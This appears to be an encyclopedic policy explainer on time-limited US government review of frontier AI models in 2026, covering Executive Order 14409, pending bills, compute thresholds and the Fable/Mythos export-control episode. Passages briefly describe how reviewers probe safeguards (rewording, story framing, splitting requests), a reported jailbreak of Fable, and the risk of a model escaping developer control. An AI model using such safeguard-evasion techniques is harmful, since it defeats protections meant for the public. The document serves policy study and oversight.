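# Government Review of Frontier AI Training and Release Under Deadlines

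## What a time-limited review of an AI model involves

In a government review of frontier AI, public officials examine the most capable AI models, usually before the developers release them. They check whether a model could help somebody break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's protections against such uses work. A time-limited review must end within a fixed period. In the United States, a 30-day period appears in both the voluntary scheme under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 and a House bill that would make review compulsory. Waiting for officials delays sales of a finished model, but ending a review early leaves part of the risk unexamined.

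A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition: a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it. The paper also gives three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly. The speed of spread is the main reason to review a model before release, because nobody can recall its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have downloaded them.

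### The bodies involved

The work falls to several public bodies, most of them American.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) tests models from within NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, sets the classified threshold for the US scheme and also decides which models cross it, a double role that the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticised for its lack of outside checks.
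- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the cyber defence of civilian federal networks.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy from inside the White House.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department's export-control office.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, though Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that those two American developers would not let it test their new ones.
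- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

CAISI is small for its task. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### What comes under review

A review can begin before a model exists. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes its abilities. Before it starts, reviewers can examine only documents describing the design, the data, the amount of computing, the developer's forecast of the model's abilities, and the developer's plans to protect the weights from theft. Anderljung and colleagues listed risk assessments before training among the stricter standards that frontier developers might have to meet.

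Once the training run is over, officials can test the model itself and its safeguards, which include the training that makes it refuse certain requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of customers' accounts. Testing the safeguards is separate from testing the model, because a model may be able to write attack software yet reliably refuse when a customer asks for it. Safeguards matter much less if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing.

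Developers keep changing their models after release, sometimes a great deal. The American AI Security Act, the House bill with the 30-day period, would require developers to give the NSA access before initial release and again before they deploy a model after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Depending on how "substantial" is defined, a company that ships an improved version every month could face anywhere from one to twelve reviews a year.

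Release, or deployment, can mean making a model available to the developer's own staff, a few selected partners or the public. The 30 days in the US scheme run before release to "trusted partners", which may happen well before public launch.

### Training compute and other triggers

Officials cannot review every model, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. Several proposals use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic in the training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

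For the usual designs of language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, uses the same threshold and covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

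Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, better data and algorithms can produce leading performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the sponsors of the Senate bill left room to change the threshold for this reason.

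Whether a model crosses a computing threshold also depends on which training counts. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would require developers to add the computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results) and other substantial changes to that of the original run. For example, a model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, putting it over a threshold of 10^26 that it would not reach on the original run alone.

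The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, uses financial thresholds instead. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The executive order defines a "covered frontier model" as one that meets a classified threshold of cyber capability. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasted this secrecy with the public criteria of the EU AI Act. A capability test has the advantage of measuring the danger more directly than counting training operations does. But a developer cannot check its own model against a secret threshold, so it has to ask the government whether the model qualifies and get an answer before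 the review proper can begin.

### What reviewers do

In a capability test, reviewers set the model tasks and score the results. For cyber risk, they might put it on a closed network and see how often it finds a flaw in a program and writes working code to exploit it. Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

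Agents, models that carry out long chains of actions without a person prompting each one, take longer to judge. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations, told the Associated Press that a correct final result can hide a serious mistake along the way. So a person or trustworthy software has to review the agent's full record of actions.

Reviewers also try to get around the safeguards, for which they need the version of the model that customers will get. They try what a determined customer would, such as rewording a forbidden request, putting it inside a story or splitting it into parts that look harmless. If they find a method that works reliably, they have shown that the safeguard is weak. Failing to find one in two weeks is little evidence that it is strong, because attackers will have months.

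The third task is reading the developer's evidence. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Senate bill would also require them to provide code, training data, weights and architecture on request. Reading this evidence is quicker than repeating the developer's experiments, but a report can be well prepared and still describe the wrong test. Reviewers can guard against this by rerunning a sample of the experiments.

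### From notice to expiry

In a review, the developer first tells the government that a model is coming and when and to whom it plans to release it, and supplies documents and access. Officials then check that the model runs on a system they can reach, that the file includes the test records, and that both sides have signed the confidentiality terms. This check can determine how long the review takes, because the review clock (the rule that fixes when a review period starts, pauses and ends) may start on the day of filing or only on the day officials accept the file as complete.

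Testing comes next and normally takes up most of the period. A lead agency keeps the timetable and collects the views of other agencies, since experts on network attacks are seldom experts on pathogens. CAISI already convenes a group of experts from across government, the TRAINS Taskforce, to comment on its evaluations. Consultation need not add much time if the other agencies review results as they come in, but waiting for a finished report adds the time they take to read it.

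The lead agency then issues a finding. It may have no concerns, recommend stronger safeguards, or conclude that the developer should hold the model back. A well-drafted rule covers the case where the agency has issued no finding by expiry, the last day of the period.

In a hypothetical case, a developer files for a "30-day review" under rules that start the clock when the filing is accepted and pause it whenever reviewers are waiting for something.

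| Calendar day | Event | Days used on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files and hopes for an answer by day 30 | Not started |
| 12 | The agency accepts the file after the developer adds missing test records | 0 |
| 22 | Reviewers ask for a version without safeguards, and the clock pauses | 10 |
| 31 | The developer delivers that version, and the clock resumes | 10 |
| 41 | A second agency wants tests on a classified network, which is busy, and the clock pauses | 20 |
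| 55 | The network is free, and the clock resumes | 20 |
| 65 | The agency issues its finding | 30 |

The agency can truthfully report that it finished in 30 days, but the developer waited 65. The wait included 12 days before the clock started and two pauses: 9 days while the developer prepared the version that reviewers wanted, and 14 while the government found room on its own network. If the rules had allowed a pause only when the developer owed something, the finding would have been due on day 51. A 30-day extension would have moved the actual due date from day 65 to day 95. If the reviewers asked for changes that counted as a substantial modification, the developer might have to file again and start over.

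A stricter clock would also have had a drawback. If it had started at filing and never paused, the deadline would have fallen on day 30, one day before the reviewers received the version without safeguards. They would have reached their finding without testing the model's full capabilities.

### Compulsion, power, time and lateness

The phrase "mandatory review" is too broad because it covers four separate choices: whether a developer must submit to review, whether the reviewer can stop the release, how long the reviewer has, and what happens if the reviewer is late. Legislators can combine these choices in almost any way.

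Compulsion and the power to stop release are the two features most often found separately. The power to stop release is legal authority to refuse, delay or reverse a deployment, not just to test and advise. The Senate bill requires developers to take part in a federal testing programme, and the text on Congress.wiki bans those who do not from deploying, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban applies to developers that refuse testing, so one that cooperates and gets bad results does not breach it.

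A draft bill from Anthropic would give the government a narrower power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), testing would be compulsory for the largest developers, but the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge.

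Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but there would be no review before release. Even when review is voluntary, the government can stop a model by other means. In June 2026, Trump signed his order, which expressly stated that it authorised no compulsory licensing, and Commerce imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce later rescinded the controls.

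The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review period under the executive order might be too short to identify the risks. That concern would apply equally to a compulsory review. The American AI Security Act has the same 30-day period, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

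The default outcome, which is what happens when officials miss the deadline, can undo the other choices. The American AI Security Act makes review compulsory and generally allows release only if the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations. But the developer may release the model if the government does not finish in time, so the NSA's power depends on whether it can meet the deadline.

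## How the United States reviewed AI models in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements letting NIST examine their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that those earlier agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

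By then Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, had alarmed officials. Its preview version found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. It then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*.

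Tom's Hardware reported that White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned executive order, an early draft of which would have made review compulsory. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model, and on 2 June he signed a version that reduced this to 30. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, described the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. If so, the 30-day period was negotiated and doesn't show how long testing takes.

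### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the review scheme in a few paragraphs. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme with advice from the White House and NIST. The order also covers the defence of federal networks and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

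The classified threshold is based on Section 3(a), and the NSA's director applies it after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Cyber ability is the only criterion, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask whether a model is covered while still developing it, so the company could get an answer before the model is ready for sale. But officials have no deadline for answering.

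Section 3(b)(ii) lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those conditions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, a federal system full of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

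The 30 days run before release to partners, so officials can have a model long before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage, so the public could get the model a day or half a year after the partners. A developer could also give officials only five days and still take part, because the 30 days are a maximum.

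Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, the developer and the government choose together which organisations get early access. This is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and banking, whose operators can look for flaws in their own systems while few others have the model. According to Mondaq's analysis, the order contains no criteria for choosing these organisations. Early access is valuable to any company whose competitors don't have it, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration.

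**Licensing.** Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal departments. Section 5 also denies anyone an enforceable right under the order, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

The order does not specify what happens after the 30-day period ends. It has no rule for extending or pausing the period, and it does not require the government to report a finding before then. Because the scheme is voluntary, the natural reading is that the developer may then go ahead. But officials who still had doubts would keep all their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

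### Fable and Mythos: 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The table combines the company's accounts with press reports, and its times are in US Eastern Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
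| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all customers |
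| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without agreement |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Some accounts say the interruption lasted 18 days and others say 19. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and customers got Fable back on the nineteenth day. Approved Mythos users waited 14 days. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, on 30 June, so their interruption lasted longer.

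The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. This applied even inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it under a doctrine called the deemed export. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone.

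#### The stated grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

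Journalists who saw the letter described it differently. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that this risk was Lutnick's reason for acting. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he only cited the laws and gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named the danger the regulation covers without offering evidence that Fable posed it. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specifics.

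In conversation, officials talked instead about the jailbreak, a method Amazon had found of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described the call at 1 pm and said officials gave no details of the threat.

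Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If those results are sound, attackers could still get the same capabilities from other models after Fable was withdrawn, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the government's response was disproportionate. Officials still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, but they published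 no tests to support the claim.

The administration's distrust of Anthropic also had older causes. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. According to the same reporting, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Separately, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explained the letter.

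In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Congress yet another account of the decision. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These statements are hard to reconcile unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high. Outsiders can't check this because no assessment has been published.

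Most likely, Amazon's report prompted the government to act, and the government used export law because it was the quickest option. It is unclear how much the earlier distrust contributed.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

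The filter on hacking requests addresses the jailbreak much better than it addresses the legal ground for the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that he withdrew the controls after a fresh evaluation of "diversion risks". But the filter cannot show whether a customer works for a foreign intelligence service. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the worry about foreign nationals.

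The directive's legal basis was contested throughout. Customers use Fable over the internet and never receive the model. Mayer Brown's lawyers cited three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote use of software as outside export control when no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of the House called the directive a significant new application of export-control powers and questioned what it would mean for other developers.

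Before 9 June, Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and Lutnick's department did not confirm an approval. Even if the government only raised no objection, Anthropic let officials test its model, released it on the date it had given them and lost it three days later. The order would not have prevented this, because it does not protect developers after their review ends.

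### GPT-5.6: 26 June to 8 July

OpenAI's turn came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and it went more quietly.

- **Before 26 June.** OpenAI showed officials its release plans and what its new models, the GPT-5.6 series, could do.
- **26 June.** At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch that day.
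- **8 July.** The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, in the words of an Axios report.

These details come from OpenAI's notice, Altman's post and the Axios report, all quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases.

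Twelve days passed between the preview and the approval. Nobody published any findings or the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, so it is unclear whether officials needed the time to run tests, confer, or let partners patch their software. The order's 30-day limit does not apply to the partner stage, when this wait occurred.

OpenAI's delay was much milder for customers than Anthropic's shutdown of Fable, because people can wait for a product they have never had. Businesses had already started to build on Fable when Anthropic switched it off, and at least one of them, Legion LegalTech, sued over the loss. This is a reason for officials to raise objections before release whenever they can.

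Officials handled both cases before the framework that the order called for existed. The classified threshold was not due until 1 August, so in June they had no finished test for deciding whether Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model. They improvised their decisions, which therefore don't show whether a 30-day review works.

### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met their deadline, but that the White House would not say who had seen the document. The White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies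 would start using them, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Officials have decent reasons to keep part of such a document secret. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them, and might point attackers to the abilities that most worry the NSA. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure. Officials could publish when the review period starts, who may extend it and how a developer asks whether its model is covered, without revealing any test questions.

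Secrecy also affects developers unequally. By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, had largely not seen them. The White House has not confirmed a claim that the framework exempts open models, and Stan's report does not settle the question because it covers only who saw the text. An exemption would be a strange choice on safety grounds, because published weights cannot be recalled.

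CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it was still unpublished on 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for access to their models.

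On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page accord, each company should have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems, but there is no enforceable federal requirement, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 3 December officials and the signatories set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place and will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

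These commitments cover how companies supervise themselves. They set no deadline for officials to finish reviewing a model, and they do not make the August framework any clearer. If officials trust the auditor, an auditor's report could still shorten a government review by giving them evidence they would otherwise have to collect themselves.

### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in practice

The administration's position is that developers cooperate by choice. Section 3(c) supports this, as does the GPT-5.6 episode, in which officials made a request and OpenAI agreed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, described the end of the Fable dispute as government and industry working together in an unprecedented way. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI developers,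 praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach." She was commenting on the order's text, before Commerce sent its letter.

Critics argue that the government now licenses the most capable models without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made this case at greatest length. It argued that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did, because officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have the model. OpenAI agreed to the request of 26 June, but it did so two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's product off the market. In June, a person familiar with the Fable episode told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. Transformer called it "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release.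 *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treated the order and the controls as signs that decisions about who may use frontier AI are moving out of open politics and into national security.

Officials' own statements are some of the best evidence that the order's pathway is not really voluntary. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. When a congressman asked Kessler, the head of export control, how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the pathway.

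Still, the licensing interpretation can be overstated. The record contains one act of compulsion and one request. The official who spoke of Mythos-level models also said that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, so most releases would be unaffected. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to comply, since a company has a great deal to lose if somebody uses its widely released model in a serious attack. A court might yet find that Commerce lacked the power it used, which would make the threat behind the requests weaker than it appeared in June.

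For the few top developers, though, licensing is a more accurate description, because they cannot count on being free to decline. The critics' sharper complaint is about how the government exercises control, and many do not object to control itself. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. While its models were offline, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process.

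Most licensing systems set out the standard an applicant must meet and how to appeal, and many set a deadline for the decision. Developers of frontier models had none of these in public form in 2026. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security, once it has identified the technical features that concern it, could publish an export-control category for models that have them. This would not need a new statute, and developers would at least know beforehand which models are likely to bring a letter from the Commerce Department.

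## The case for review without a power to stop release

Many people who want the government to test frontier models do not want it to decide whether developers may release them. The Trump administration says even the testing should be voluntary. OpenAI would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision to the developer. Both positions are based on the belief that most of a review's benefit comes from what officials and the public learn, and that a power to block release would add delay and invite abuse.

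### Voluntary review with a short window

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House fact sheet on the June order, says the government should work with innovators and "not stifle them". It also says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and wants the safest technology in use quickly.

The case is strongest for cyber risk. Early access lets utilities and software makers repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. This requires officials to have access and time, but not the power to refuse release.

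The argument is weaker for biology. A hospital that learns a month early that a model can help somebody make a pathogen has no equivalent of a software patch to protect its patients. The order covers only cyber capability, so its supporters have not had to deal with this problem.

Supporters also want to avoid a licensing queue. If every release needed approval, a backlog at one agency would delay launches that companies had planned months ahead. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that a voluntary process lets the government learn about new capabilities and set basic expectations without slowing innovation. George Ng of GGWP, a content-moderation company, said it also gives officials and developers time to work out which models need review and how to review them. This is a good argument while the tests are immature, because a licensing statute passed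 now might lock in a bad test for years.

The last argument is that this kind of review leaves less room for political favouritism, because an official who cannot refuse a release cannot demand anything in exchange for approving it. But under the order, officials still help choose who gets early access, and they have published no criteria for the choice.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists made two proposals that would address this and other weaknesses while keeping the scheme voluntary. First, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on an organisation's function, so a power company left off the list could see why. Second, the Defense Department would appoint some federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies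 would still make the final decision.

These centres work under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would probably find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA. The Federation accepts that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. With a 30-day maximum, the centres would have to work alongside the NSA rather than after it.

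Developers may feel they have to take part even if review is voluntary. Lisa Falzone of Athena Security told TechTarget that businesses might treat a federal review as a sign that they can trust a model. Supporters can count this as a success, since pressure from customers would lead developers to take part without a legal requirement. Such a review would favour big companies, though. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, a compliance firm, noted that big companies have more resources and can absorb a review period more easily than smaller competitors.

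### Regulating developers instead of models

A related argument is that reviewing models one at a time is the wrong approach. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that the law cover large AI developers, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research or computing. It estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

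The main evidence came from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, which matters for cyber risk, but it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also perform better when they use more computing to answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing.

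Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include compute used to produce artificial training data or to run failed experiments. They also asked what happens when a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could answer each question, but developers would have a reason to plan their training around the answers, and officials would then have to audit the developers.

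A threshold based on spending avoids most of this. It also lets regulators examine risks that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or careless handling of secret algorithms. If much of the danger comes from what a company does all year, a 30-day test before launch covers only part of it, and continuous supervision could find more without delaying any product.

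This only partly supports review without a veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought regulation should, at least for now, mainly reduce uncertainty about the risks, and officials can gather information without the power to block releases. But they took no position on how strict the rules should be. Congress could adopt their threshold and still give a regulator the power to stop any release by the companies above it.

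### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), is the fullest plan for compulsory testing without a veto over release.

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it the money, staff and legal powers to test frontier models.
2. Once CAISI is ready, developers must submit their most capable models before public release. They resubmit later versions only if those cross a set threshold.
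3. CAISI tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the risk of the system that customers would get, and recommends mitigations. It must finish within a statutory period, for which OpenAI proposed no number of days.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings and its own response.
5. If CAISI is late because it lacks people, hardware or time, the developer may release the model without penalty.

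Suppose CAISI finds that a reworded request gets a model to explain a step in making a pathogen in three attempts out of ten, and recommends a stronger filter. The developer thinks the filter would block too many honest biologists and launches without it. This breaks no rule as long as the developer publishes the finding and its response. Customers and journalists can then judge the decision. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will have a document showing that the company knew of the weakness.

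OpenAI would also put pressure on large developers by requiring an annual independent audit and reports of serious incidents, and by denying them blanket protection from liability for severe harm. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation. That rule would give developers a strong reason to have their systems evaluated, though as written it sets no passing mark.

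The more that developers and officials remove from what they publish, the less pressure publication puts on the developer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI would let companies redact their safety reports on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan suggested that companies also file a full version with a regulator. CAISI's findings would need similar treatment, because nobody should publish a working method for getting round a model's safeguards.

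#### The capacity condition

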